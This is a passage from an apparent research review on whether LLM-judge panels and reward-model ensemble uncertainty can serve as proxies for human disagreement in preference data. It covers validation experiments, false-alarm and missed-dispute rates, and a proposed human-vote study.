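Ba and colleagues tested whether their scores could identify the panel's mistakes, meaning cases where the majority verdict differed from a single reference label. They did not test ambiguity or sensitivity against disagreement among people. On Chatbot Arena, the panel was wrong about 34% of the time. A combination of the three scores identified its mistakes with an AUROC of 0.696, compared with 0.674 for the entropy of the judges' average probability and 0.625 for the entropy of their votes.

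For preferences, some of these mistakes can come from human disagreement. If 60% of people prefer A, a panel that correctly predicts the majority will still differ from one randomly chosen person's label 40% of the time. Some of the AUROC could therefore come from identifying pairs on which people disagree, but we cannot measure how much with only one label per pair.

### Models from different providers

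The make-up of a panel affects how much its members disagree. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, had four models from three providers label 825 remarks by mathematics tutors, choosing from 30 labels. Each model labeled the remarks once with no persona and once as each of two education experts, using personas drawn from the experts' doctoral theses. Cohen's kappa was about 0.68 to 0.90 between labels from the same model under different personas, but only 0.48 to 0.64 between labels from different models with the same expert persona.

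Personas also disagreed with each other much less often than the experts they imitated. The two experts initially gave different labels to 336 of the 825 remarks (41%), while GPT-4o's imitations of them differed on 110 (13%). The researchers therefore built their main panel from six providers' models. This made the predictions more varied, but the models don't necessarily vary in the way people do, since some of their differences may arise because some models are worse at the task.

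The study supports a different reading of panel disagreement, as a sign that the panel may be wrong. He and colleagues took the majority label from three models and found that it matched the experts' final label less often as the models disagreed more. The experts had settled on that final label through discussion, so even remarks that had divided them were given a single correct answer. The drop in accuracy could therefore come from ambiguous remarks, model error, or both.

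The experts' first, independent labels for the same 825 remarks still exist and could help separate these explanations. If panel disagreement predicted mistakes on the 489 remarks where the experts initially agreed, it would reflect model error there. If panel disagreement were no higher on the 336 disputed remarks than on those 489, it would not be a measure of expert disagreement. The paper reports neither comparison.

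Adding more models to a panel may not add much information. *LLMAdBench* concludes from agreement among eight LLM judges that extra judges do not necessarily measure a preference independently. A majority vote of the eight also predicted human choices less well than one small model trained on human preferences.

As the title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* suggests, a panel can be worth far fewer independent judges than it has members. If the errors of each pair of judges have a correlation of ρ, a panel of n judges is worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Nine judges are then worth two when ρ is 0.44, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that above 2.3. In the panel for the political texts, seven of the 13 models came from OpenAI or Anthropic. If models from one company tend to vote alike, the panel's apparent disagreement depends partly on how many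 models each company contributed.

### From codebooks to preferences

Coders using a codebook apply someone else's rule, and many of their disagreements are about which cases it covers. In the political texts, they had to decide whether routine thanks in Parliament counted as emotive rhetoric, and whether a threat to a country's survival counted as a security issue. Adding a sentence to the codebook could settle either question, but no rule can settle whether the long or the short answer about the necklace is better, because that depends on which one a person likes.

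The results should carry over best to preference pairs where the request is unclear. In Zhang and colleagues' coding, about a fifth of diverging pairs involved an underspecified task, and different models may interpret such a prompt differently, just as people do. Verbosity was a more common cause, and people can disagree about it even when they understand the task the same way. A panel would detect this kind of disagreement only if its models' preferences varied similarly. Models trained on merged preferences may instead all reflect the majority's preference. The LLM judge in that study picked a winner about as often when people disagreed as when they agreed.

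Preference comparisons can also include ties, which have no equivalent in yes-or-no coding. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), annotators compared 120 pairs of answers, and 63% of their disagreements were between someone who declared a tie and someone who chose a winner. When both chose a winner, they agreed well, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.68. The political texts therefore cannot show whether a panel can distinguish this mild disagreement over ties from a conflict between opposite preferences. The study also left out the annotator who agreed least with the others, which is reasonable when building a reference for judges but unhelpful for measuring disagreement.

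Using several providers could even create a new method effect. The responses in preference data often come from language models, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examines how a judge's preferences depend on its model family. If each judge favours responses from its own family, a mixed panel will disagree about responses from two of those families, whatever people think of them. This could not happen with speeches and news articles written by people.

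Researchers have already collected data that could be used to study panels on preferences. For example, *SP2DPO* collected nine ratings for each UltraFeedback pair, which could show how much of the variation comes from the model and how much from the prompt. Testing whether either part tracks human disagreement would also require human votes, and the paper leaves the comparison with human judgments to future work.

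## Experiments that change one cause at a time

Pairs that divide people may also be hard to judge, close in quality or unfamiliar to the model, so a correlation with human votes can't show which of these properties a proxy responds to. An experiment can change one property while holding the others fixed. A proxy for disagreement should rise when people become more divided about a set of pairs, and stay the same when the model learns more but people's opinions don't change.

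A proxy for disagreement must change when disagreement changes and stay the same when only other causes change. Total uncertainty, the entropy of a model's average prediction, rises when labels become noisier and also when training data are scarce. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to show that a score can follow the right cause without separating it from others. Experiments also provide the evidence needed under Borsboom's causal definition of validity, because they show whether changes in disagreement change the score.

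Votes can affect an ensemble or a dropout model only through the training labels, so researchers have to retrain the model after changing the votes. An ordinary LLM judge never receives the votes, so researchers have to test it by changing something that both people and the judge read, such as the prompt or the instructions.

An ensemble like Gleave and Irving's, whose members each learn from a random half of the votes, shows how the two tests can come apart. This table gives the expected results for similar pairs with one vote each when a researcher changes either the number of votes or how they divide:

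| Votes | Standard deviation across members | Mean member entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 100, evenly split | 0.050 | 0.69 |
| 400, evenly split | 0.025 | 0.69 |
| 100, split 90–10 | 0.030 | 0.32 |

Quadrupling the votes halves the spread, although people are as divided as before. Changing the split from even to 90–10 reduces the spread by less than quadrupling the votes does. Mean member entropy passes both tests, but only because every member in this example has learned a realistic vote share.

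### Reward ensembles with known vote shares

Gleave and Irving ran an early test of ensemble spread on human comparisons of summaries, using language models that are small by current standards (117 million to 1.3 billion parameters). They repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random from a pool of about 93,000 and revealed the human label for the one on which the ensemble's predictions varied most. After 4,096 labels, the reward model was not significantly more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons. Choosing the comparisons with the least confident predictions did no better. Gleave and Irving suspect that this second rule favours pairs with very noisy labels.

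To test whether the spread itself was the problem, the researchers replaced the human labels with synthetic ones. They trained an "oracle" reward model on all the human comparisons and drew new labels from its predicted probabilities, so they knew the exact vote share behind every label. They then trained ensembles on part of the data and compared each pair's spread with the error in the ensemble's prediction. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, so spread explained at most about 13% of the variation in error.

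Part of this weakness arises because the scores are tested against actual errors, which depend partly on luck. Even a perfect uncertainty score predicts only the typical size of an error. If errors are normally distributed and typically twice as large on one pair as on another, the first pair will still have the smaller error about 30% of the time. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, found that estimates of epistemic uncertainty tracked how uncertain a model should be, given its data, much better than they tracked its actual errors.

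Gleave and Irving compared the spread with model error but not with the known vote shares. Their experiment therefore shows that spread was a weak measure of ignorance, but not whether it measured disagreement. They could have tested this directly with the same design by correlating spread with the oracle's p(1 − p) and then repeating the test with more training data.

Some newer systems allow even less variation between ensemble members than Gleave and Irving did. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) trains only small output heads on a frozen network and treats the standard deviation of their scores as epistemic uncertainty.

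Later results on choosing preference data are mixed and often use other uncertainty scores. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues selected prompts by the entropy of a language model's responses, then selected response pairs by the gap in their implied rewards. With AI judges labeling the data, this method had no meaningful advantage over random selection and took about 20 times as long per update, though it did prevent some severe losses of general ability in one small model. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports a selection rule that consistently beat its baselines on a set of human preferences. On the same data, choosing pairs by model uncertainty alone improved accuracy slowly at first but eventually reached a similar level.

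*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) used ensemble spread to train models that check individual reasoning steps. It found that ensemble spread and prediction entropy complemented each other, which suggests that they carry different information.

A score's success at choosing data is weak evidence of what it measures. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) compared fourteen methods on images with repeated human labels. Some methods ranked at the top on one task, such as choosing data, but at the bottom on another, such as identifying avoidable errors.

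### Whether estimates of noise and ignorance separate

If mean entropy measures disagreement and mutual information measures ignorance, the two should not rank items almost identically. Mucsányi and colleagues found strong correlations between them on ImageNet. The correlations were also strong on CIFAR-10, a smaller set of photographs in ten classes, where they were at least 0.93 for eleven of twelve methods. These results look like a direct failure of discriminant validity by Campbell and Fiske's criteria.

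De Jong and colleagues and Paplhám and colleagues object that accurate estimates of two quantities should correlate if the quantities do. When the items that divide people are also the hardest to learn, a low correlation between the estimates would be a mistake. Wizgall and colleagues therefore built tasks where they could calculate the true values of both uncertainties. They kept the inputs of 13 real datasets but generated the outcomes from known functions with known noise. The true uncertainties had an average rank correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.36 for the estimates from a standard ensemble and 0.50 for those from dropout. The estimates from one method based on decision trees had a correlation of 1.00.

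This result is more favorable to ensembles and dropout than the ImageNet result, but it may not carry over to preferences. The models predicted a number and estimated the noise separately. A Bradley-Terry model gives only one probability per pair, from which researchers must calculate both uncertainty estimates. A realistic correlation between the two estimates doesn't make either one accurate. In the same study, the methods' estimates of epistemic uncertainty correlated with the true values at only 0.16 to 0.69.

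Experiments avoid the problem of deciding how strongly the estimates ought to correlate. de Jong and colleagues changed the amount of training data in one experiment and shuffled a growing share of the labels in another. They then calculated how closely each estimate followed the resulting change in the model's accuracy. This table shows the size of those correlations, ignoring their direction, for an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet:

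| What changed | Mutual information | Mean member entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of training data | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Share of labels shuffled | 0.02 | 1.00 |

Mutual information changed with the amount of data but not with the noise in the labels, as its designers intended. It would therefore be a poor proxy for disagreement, and so would ensemble spread if it behaves similarly. Mean entropy changed with the label noise, as a disagreement proxy should, but it also changed with the amount of data. On CIFAR-10, it usually rose as the training set grew, so a developer who collected more data could see apparent disagreement increase while people's opinions stayed the same.

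These correlations use dataset-wide averages at a few settings, so a small but steady change can produce a correlation near 1. They show which causes affect an estimate, but not by how much or whether the estimate ranks individual items correctly. Random label shuffling is only a stand-in for human disagreement, although divided groups and random choices produce the same labels when each item gets a single vote.

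The results differed when three models started from the same pretrained network, as reward models usually do. Mutual information was small overall but closely tracked label noise, with a correlation above 0.9, compared with 0.31 for models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. It still tracked the amount of data to some extent (0.73). A fine-tuned ensemble's spread might therefore rise with human disagreement, but a developer couldn't tell whether a high value came from disagreement or from too little data.

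*Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* makes a more targeted change, swapping up to half of the cat and dog labels in CIFAR-10. This is closer to a population that disagrees about one kind of item and agrees about the rest. The aleatoric estimate rose with the share of labels swapped, but items with a high aleatoric estimate still tended to have a high epistemic one. This relation hardly changed with the amount of noise, so the paper attributes it to the model rather than the labels.

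Better calibration may help. *JUCAL* (2026) calibrates epistemic and aleatoric estimates together. Its epistemic estimates fell with more training data on all six datasets tested, while its aleatoric estimates usually showed no systematic decrease. The second test requires this pattern, but the comparison did not involve human votes.

A researcher can also change a proxy's value without changing the people or the data. De Jong and colleagues found that the dropout rate substantially affected how well the epistemic estimate separated the two causes. In *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision*, Cui, Huang and Abeynayake (2026) train ensembles with a setting that encourages or suppresses differences between members, while the annotators' labels stay the same.

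### A clearer codebook

The experiments above changed labels or training data, but Nakamura and colleagues changed the instructions that people and models read. For one of their political science tasks, labelling whether texts discussed an adversary's domestic politics, they rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions, explicit inclusion and exclusion rules, and guidance for mixed cases. The same three coders and 13 models then relabelled the same 100 texts.

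Agreement among the coders, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the coders, and several reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two weaker models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, agreed with the coders less than before, perhaps because they couldn't apply the longer instructions consistently.

The coders' improvement is not conclusive by itself, because they were the researchers who had developed the new codebook and they had already labelled the texts once. In a separate experiment that avoided both problems, the researchers randomly assigned crowd workers to the old codebook (10 people) or the new one (12), and both groups labelled the same 20 texts. Disagreement, measured as 2p(1 − p), was 0.42 with the old codebook and 0.29 with the new one. The 95% interval for the reduction was 0.03 to 0.23. Clearer rules therefore reduced disagreement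 about the same texts.

For the claim about proxies to hold, the models must also disagree less with one another on those texts. The main results for the new codebook compare each model with the coders. These comparisons do not determine how much the models disagreed with one another. Suppose two models each differ from a coder on 30% of texts with the old codebook and 15% with the new one. The models could differ from each other on up to 60% of texts before the change and up to 30% after it, so they could have disagreed on 20% both times.

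The models might also have shared one reading of the old codebook and then all switched to the one the coders preferred. Their agreement with people would rise, but their disagreement with one another would be low both before and after the switch. The two weaker models could even increase the panel's disagreement. If they chose one label for a text and the other eleven chose another, the panel's score would be 0.26, about the average for texts that divided the coders in the original tasks.

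All 13 models labelled the texts with both codebooks, so the researchers could calculate the panel's disagreement under each codebook without collecting new data. The most useful comparison would be text by text. If the panel is a good proxy, its disagreement should drop most for the texts where the crowd workers' disagreement dropped most.

The 64 prompt variants from the same study give a rough idea of how much rules matter in general. Including the classification rules raised a model's average agreement with the coders by about 3 percentage points, more than any other part of the prompt did. This gain is much smaller than the new codebook's effect on the coders, but it is an average over 14 tasks, and the new codebook replaced unusually vague instructions.

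### Manipulations not yet tried on preference data

Zhang and colleagues came close to this kind of experiment by training similar reward models on merged labels and on individual votes, but three more informative manipulations remain to be tried.

One experiment is to add training pairs labelled by the same annotators. Researchers could train ensembles on 10%, 50% and all of the training votes in MultiPref, then score the same held-out pairs each time. People's opinions about those pairs would not change, so a score that measures disagreement should not change either. De Jong and colleagues trained for more passes when they used less data to avoid underfitting, and a preference experiment would need the same precaution. It should also compare scores pair by pair, since the average can stay constant while the ranking of pairs changes.

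Another experiment keeps the pairs and the number of votes but replaces the annotators. A proxy should then change most on the pairs where the two populations split differently. MultiPref has only two crowdworker votes and two expert votes per pair, which is too few for a good test. An ordinary LLM judge's score doesn't depend on who the annotators are, so where the populations split differently, it can match at most one of them.

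For tests that change only the labels, *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) divides the percentage increase in the epistemic estimate by the percentage increase in the aleatoric estimate. It treats a ratio above 0.3 as a sign of substantial contamination. If more divided votes raised mean entropy (the aleatoric estimate) by 40% and mutual information (the epistemic estimate) by 4%, the ratio would be 0.1.

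The remaining manipulation clarifies the prompt and keeps both responses the same. Researchers could revise the HelpSteer2 prompt about pretending to be a PostgreSQL server to request only the server's output, leaving people little reason to prefer a description of the server. Adding "answer in two sentences" to the necklace prompt would make clear which length the user wants. Researchers would randomly assign annotators to the original or the clarified prompt and calculate the proxy for both. They would also need a third version that changes the wording but leaves the request just as vague. People should be as divided over that version as over the original, so if the proxy decreased for both new versions, it would be responding to the wording.

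## False alarms and missed disagreement

A proxy can signal disagreement where people agree (a false positive) or give no signal where people disagree (a false negative). These errors have different causes and consequences, and a correlation with human votes does not measure how often each occurs. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, compared eight image classifiers with human votes and reported enough counts to calculate both error rates.

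### Error rates for eight vision models

The classifiers came from three model families and were trained on one label per image. Singh and Pakrashi tested them on two datasets with multiple human labels per image. In FER+, up to ten people chose one of eight emotions for each face. In CIFAR-10H, about 51 people chose one of ten classes, such as "cat" or "truck", for each of 10,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10.

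The rank correlation between a single model's uncertainty and the entropy of the human votes was 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and 0.41 to 0.55 on FER+. The average entropy of all eight models' predictions had slightly higher correlations, 0.36 and 0.57. Disagreement between the models' chosen classes had lower correlations than that average, 0.32 and 0.42, which fits the theoretical argument for using mean entropy rather than the spread between models.

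In the table below, an alarm means the eight models did not all choose the same class, and a dispute means the human votes were not unanimous.

| | FER+ | CIFAR-10H |
|---|---|---|
| People and models both divided | 1,376 | 1,391 |
| Only people divided | 1,195 | 5,044 |
| Only models divided | 186 | 255 |
| Neither divided | 815 | 3,310 |
| Disputed images caught (sensitivity) | 53.5% | 21.6% |
| Undisputed images left alone (specificity) | 81.4% | 92.8% |
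| Undisputed images wrongly flagged | 18.6% | 7.2% |
| Alarms that were right | 88% | 85% |

The figures in the last row are high mainly because most images count as disputed. Flagging images at random would have been right 72% of the time on FER+ and 64% on CIFAR-10H. A better summary is that disputed images were about three times as likely as the others to set off the alarm. This ratio was almost the same on both datasets (2.9 and 3.0), so an alarm was equally informative on each, but alarms were much rarer on CIFAR-10H.

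Singh and Pakrashi note that the FER+ training labels were majority votes, while the CIFAR-10 labels were not, and that this may be related to the better results on FER+. But the models were also less accurate on the faces in FER+, which gave them more opportunities to disagree. The two MobileNet models, for example, were right about 78% of the time on FER+ and 93% to 95% of the time on CIFAR-10H.

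### What counts as a dispute

The catch rate on CIFAR-10H is low partly because an image counts as disputed if even one of about 51 people dissents. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues asked online workers to label 200 images each as quickly and accurately as possible. They excluded only the 14 workers who scored below 75% on obvious check images, so some careless clicks probably remain.

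If each person slips on 1% of images, the chance that all 51 avoid a slip on a given image is 0.99⁵¹, or 60%, so 40% of undisputed images would look divided. At a slip rate of 2%, 64% of images would look divided, the same share as in the actual data, even if nobody really disagreed about any of them.

Slips can't be the whole explanation, because random slips would not be more common on the images where the models also disagree. A rough correction assumes that the slip rate is 1% and that the models disagree as rarely on images with slips as on unanimous ones. Slips would then account for about 2,390 of the 6,435 disputed images, and the alarm would catch 30% of the rest, compared with 22% of all disputed images. On FER+, where each image has only ten votes and so fewer chances for a slip, the same correction raises the catch rate only from 53.5% to 55%.

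Most of the disputes on CIFAR-10H are also mild. Singh and Pakrashi report that most disputed images have a vote entropy well below 0.075, on a scale where 1 means an even split over all ten classes. If 49 of 51 people choose one class and the other two both choose another, the entropy is already 0.072. *Capturing human categorization of natural images* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2020) describes high consensus on most images in the same votes and real disagreement on a smaller number.

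A stricter definition would count only that smaller group as disputed. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, identified 886 images with an entropy of at least 0.25. The eight models disagreed on 1,646 images, so at most 54% of their alarms could be right under this definition. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) uses a set of 441 images on which at most 90% of people agreed whether the image belonged to a given class. Using that set would lower the maximum to 27%.

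The catch rate would probably rise under a stricter definition of disagreement, because strong splits should be easier to detect. The published counts do not give the new rate. Some misses would remain, because human disagreement covered the dataset's full range even among images on which all eight models chose the same class.

Data cleaning can change the error rates too. Barsoum, Zhang and colleagues (2016) collected the FER+ votes. *Training Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition with Crowd-Sourced Label Distribution* describes their outlier rule, which appears to discard any emotion with a single vote and would therefore make a 9–1 split unanimous. Annotators can also vote unanimously while unsure. Collins and colleagues point out that if every annotator is 51% sure of one class, all of them will choose it. Some of the 255 false alarms on CIFAR-10H could therefore be images that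 everyone found unclear.

*CROWDLAB* (2022) warns that CIFAR-10H is easier to label than most datasets and has far more annotators per item. With the three to five votes per item typical of preference data, annotators' mistakes create fewer false disagreements, but the votes are more likely to miss real disagreement by chance.

### Where false alarms come from

Ensemble spread is most likely to give a false alarm on an unfamiliar topic, such as the obscure database language in the earlier example, where all five annotators preferred the same answer. The same kind of error occurred with dark-skinned faces in Ghandeharioun and colleagues' experiment.

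Hard questions with one right answer can also divide a panel of models. For example, models might disagree about which of two responses gives the correct deadline for a legal claim in Colombia, even though lawyers would agree. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of questions, while at least one model was right on 98.4%. So on at least 14.1% of questions, the panel was divided, with the majority wrong and another model right.

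*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* supports the same reading. On the questions where a model's own answers varied least, other models disagreed with it more when its answer was wrong. Their disagreement was a sign of error, but it is little evidence of whether informed people would disagree.

Tomov and colleagues illustrate the difference with two medical questions. People with type 1 diabetes lack one hormone, insulin, so a model that is unsure which hormone it is must be missing knowledge. Type 2 diabetes has several suitable medications, so a model that spreads its predictions over them may be right to do so. When the researchers tested uncertainty measures on questions with several valid answers, the measures became almost useless for identifying where a model's predictions were wrong.

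Near-identical responses mainly affect perturbation sensitivity and mean entropy. If two responses differ only because one begins with "Sure" and the other with "Of course", most people would choose "no preference" if they could. A judge that has to pick one will have a preference close to 0.5, and a small change in wording can reverse its verdict, but ensemble spread should stay near zero. Zhang and colleagues' reward models had a related problem. Their average score gap was smallest on pairs that most people saw as ties.

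Methods that ask a model the same question repeatedly can also count harmless variety as uncertainty. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found this for questions with several valid answers, because a good model gives different answers to such questions on different runs. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) calls it "inflation" when a model's answers vary although the question has only one meaning, which leads a method to overestimate the question's ambiguity.

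The order of the responses can cause a false alarm even when one response is clearly better. Imagine two packing lists for a desert hike, one of which leaves out water. Everyone would choose the complete list. If a judge is strongly biased toward whichever response comes first, swapping the order would change its verdict, and a perturbation test based on such swaps would give this pair a high uncertainty score.

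One unusual model can have a large effect on a panel. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for patterns in the errors of 24 models on multiple-choice questions. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter and not the question. The pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and only a weaker pattern remained without that model.

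A preference for one position can instead hide disagreement if all the models share it. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine language models 1,000 preference pairs in random order and told them not to let position influence them. All nine still leaned towards response A. On a close pair, such judges could agree because they share this lean, whatever the two responses say.

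Combining several uncertainty scores may not separate false alarms from real disagreement. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that adding a separate signal of whether a question was ambiguous to a predictor that already used several uncertainty measures improved its prediction of model errors.

### Where missed disagreement comes from

Training on majority labels makes disputed pairs look settled, and using more annotators per label makes this worse. If 60% of people prefer gentle feedback on a poem to blunt feedback, the majority among five annotators will favour the gentle response 68% of the time, and the majority among 25 will do so 85% of the time.

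*How many labelers do you have?* proves a general version of this. In its model, when there are many labellers, the log-odds predicted after training on majority votes grow with the square root of the number of labellers, so four times as many labellers would roughly double the log-odds.

Training on the full distribution of votes helps a model's uncertainty track human disagreement. In *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models*, Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2025) measured how strongly the entropy of a model's predictions correlated with the entropy of human labels. With single-label training, the correlations on CIFAR-10H were only 0.22 for dropout and 0.21 for an ensemble. Adding human vote shares to the training raised the dropout correlation to 0.34 on CIFAR-10H, and from 0.34 to 0.47 on a set of noisy photographs.

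Adjusting a model after training may not solve the problem if the adjustment also uses merged labels. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) examines a method that outputs a set of plausible answers with a guaranteed chance of including the right one. Calibrating the method on majority labels for an ambiguous task produces sets that fall short of that guarantee.

Models can also miss a dispute because they share assumptions. If a prompt asks for the rules of football, one response might explain the American game and the other association football. British and American annotators would probably disagree about which is better, but a panel of models trained mainly on American text might unanimously choose the first. In *Why Don't You Know?*, models tended to settle on one interpretation of an ambiguous question, and their uncertainty was lower on such questions than on ones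 they simply got wrong.

Kohli's main experiment measured the effect of shared errors. For each of 1,000 items, the nine judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each item also had labels from 100 people. The entropy of the judges' votes had a correlation of 0.30 with the entropy of the human votes. The judges were unanimous on 319 items, but at least 80% of people agreed on only 179. At least 140 of the unanimous verdicts were therefore on items where fewer than 80% of people agreed.

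On 51 items, all nine judges chose a label that the human majority had rejected. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46.

Models share errors in other tasks too. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), agreement on 90 items had a kappa of 0.60 between two leading models and 0.17 between two human readers. One of those readers was a non-expert who agreed poorly with every other rater, so the human figure may be unusually low.

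Better models may make this worse, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more similar among accurate models and among models from the same developer. But shared errors do not remove the whole signal. The panel in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* still disagreed far more on the political texts that divided the human coders.

Ensemble spread can miss consistent disagreement between groups of people even when the training data include every vote, because every ensemble member learns the same vote share. Suppose a user's dog has died, and 70% of people always prefer a response that offers plain sympathy while 30% always prefer one that offers religious comfort. Every member should then favour plain sympathy by the same margin.

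A model's accuracy does not reveal this error. When Singh and Pakrashi's eight models agreed on an image that had divided people, they chose the correct class for 1,092 of the 1,195 faces and 5,036 of the 5,044 photographs. Many of the human disagreements were between similar classes, such as cats and dogs or sad and neutral expressions. A reward model can likewise match the majority preference on every pair without showing which pairs have a large minority.

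Some views never reach the model because nobody who holds them labelled the data. Suppose one response explains a regional slang word as friendly and another explains it as an insult. Annotators from elsewhere might all prefer the first, while people from the region object to it. If people from the region make up 10% of users, five annotators drawn at random will include none of them 59% of the time. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection across Arabic dialects, cites evidence that annotators' beliefs and identities shape what they consider offensive.

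The usual test of a proxy can't detect this error if its human votes come from the same pool. The test would treat the slang pair as undisputed and count a low score as correct. Replacing annotators with language models could narrow the range of views further. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models disagree less than people when they label content for safety.

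### How often an alarm would be right

The reliability of an alarm depends on how common disputes are. If π is the share of disputed pairs, then

share of alarms that are right = sensitivity × π / (sensitivity × π + false alarm rate × (1 − π))

Disputes are rarer in preference data than on FER+. By Zhang and colleagues' definition, 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2 and 39% in MultiPref diverge, and 11% in MultiPref have strong preferences on both sides. This table applies the FER+ error rates to 1,000 pairs, purely as an illustration:

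| Disputed pairs | Disputes caught | Disputes missed | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 59 | 51 | 165 | 26% |
| 24% | 128 | 112 | 141 | 48% |
| 39% | 209 | 181 | 113 | 65% |
| 72%, as on FER+ | 385 | 335 | 52 | 88% |

The models and their error rates are the same in every row, but the share of correct alarms falls from 88% to 26%. The absence of an alarm doesn't reliably indicate agreement either, since about 15% of the unflagged pairs would be disputed in the second row and 27% in the third. With the CIFAR-10H rates, alarms would be right about as often (49% and 66%), but would catch only 52 of the 240 disputes in the second row.

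Even these figures are probably optimistic for ordinary reward models. Treated as a yes-or-no score, the FER+ alarm has an AUROC of (1 + 0.535 − 0.186)/2, or 0.67. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, using small score gaps to detect disagreement gave an AUROC close to 0.5, which is chance. When 24% of pairs are disputed, an alarm no better than chance would be right about only 24% of the pairs it flags.

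### Which error costs more

Acting on an alarm is worthwhile on average only if the gains from correct alarms outweigh the losses from false ones. The gain from each correct alarm must be at least 1.1 times the loss from each false one when 48% of alarms are correct, and at least 2.8 times the loss when 26% are.

When a developer deletes the flagged pairs, false alarms usually do more harm than missed disputes. A false alarm removes a clear label, possibly on an unfamiliar topic where it would help the model most, while a missed dispute leaves in a pair that would have been there without the filter. If 24% of pairs are disputed, the filter would delete about 270 of every 1,000 pairs, and people would agree on more than half of those deleted.

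Even correctly removing a disputed item may do little good, because disputed items can be informative. Barsoum and colleagues found that networks trained on the distribution of votes were more than one percentage point more accurate than those trained on majority labels. Peterson and colleagues found that training on all the votes raised accuracy from 49.4% to 51.4% on the images least like the training data. Neither study tested filtering, but both trained on disagreement that a filter would remove.

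When a developer uses the alarm to decide which pairs people should review, missed disputes do more harm than false alarms. Collecting four extra votes on each of the 270 flagged pairs would take about 1,080 votes, including about 560 on pairs that people agree on. Checking every pair would take 4,000 votes. The flagged pairs would include 128 disputes, compared with about 65 among the same number of randomly chosen pairs. A missed pair keeps its single label, and no one has a reason to look at it again. Singh and Pakrashi similarly describe unnecessary review as reducing efficiency, not safety.

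A developer can miss less disagreement by sending more pairs to people, but a confidence cut-off may have to be very strict. Singh and Pakrashi tried accepting images automatically when the models' average confidence exceeded 0.95. On CIFAR-10H, this rule accepted 84% of the images, and their counts imply that those images contained about 64% of the human disagreement, measured by total vote entropy. On FER+, it accepted 49% of the images, which contained 31% of the disagreement.

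**Representing several views.** Which error is worse depends on the question. For questions of taste or values, missing a disagreement is usually worse than raising a false alarm. In the example of the dog's death, a missed disagreement would mean that every user receives plain sympathy, although three in ten prefer religious comfort, and the developer would see no sign of a problem. A false alarm would only lead the model to offer a choice that few people need.

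For factual questions, a false alarm is usually worse than a missed disagreement. A model that presented two legal deadlines as equally reasonable views could cause someone to lose a claim. Hard factual questions are also likely to cause false alarms, so a developer should check whether a question has a correct answer before treating disagreement among models as a range of legitimate opinions.

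## A study that could validate a proxy

No one has directly tested ensemble spread or dropout variance against people's votes on individual preference pairs. Researchers could run that test with 640 new pairs and 38,400 human judgments. At a minute per judgment and $14 an hour, the rate paid in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, wages would come to about $9,000.

### Pairs and people

The researchers would use 64 pairs of responses from each of ten topics. In half of each topic's pairs, only one response would give the correct answer to the prompt, and in the other half the choice would be a matter of taste or judgment. Each half would be split evenly between pairs with similar responses and pairs with clearly different ones. Both the pairs and the votes should be new, because an LLM judge may have seen public datasets in training.

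Assigning familiarity is easier than measuring it, so the researchers would set it through the training data. They would train one ensemble without data on five of the topics and another without data on the other five, then score all 640 pairs with both. Each pair would be familiar to one ensemble and unfamiliar to the other, and its human votes would be the same in both cases.

The annotators would come from a stated population, such as British adults who use a chatbot every week. Thirty annotators would judge each pair, choosing "A", "B", "equally good" or "can't judge", and 20 of them would judge it again a week later. Ten other people would rate how hard the pair is to judge.

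| Element | What it buys |
|---|---|
| Pairs with and without a correct answer | Shows whether the proxy mistakes hard questions for matters of taste |
| Similar and different responses | Separates near-ties from strong disagreement |
| Topics withheld from training | Shows whether the proxy responds to missing data |
| 30 first answers per pair | Measures the vote split |
| 20 repeat answers per pair | Separates persistent disagreement from wavering |
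| "Equally good" and "can't judge" | Keeps indifference and lack of knowledge from appearing as votes |
| Difficulty ratings from other people | Measures difficulty without sharing the votes' random errors |

People's error rate can't serve as the measure of difficulty here, because on a pair with a correct answer, the wrong votes also cause the disagreement.

### Repeated answers

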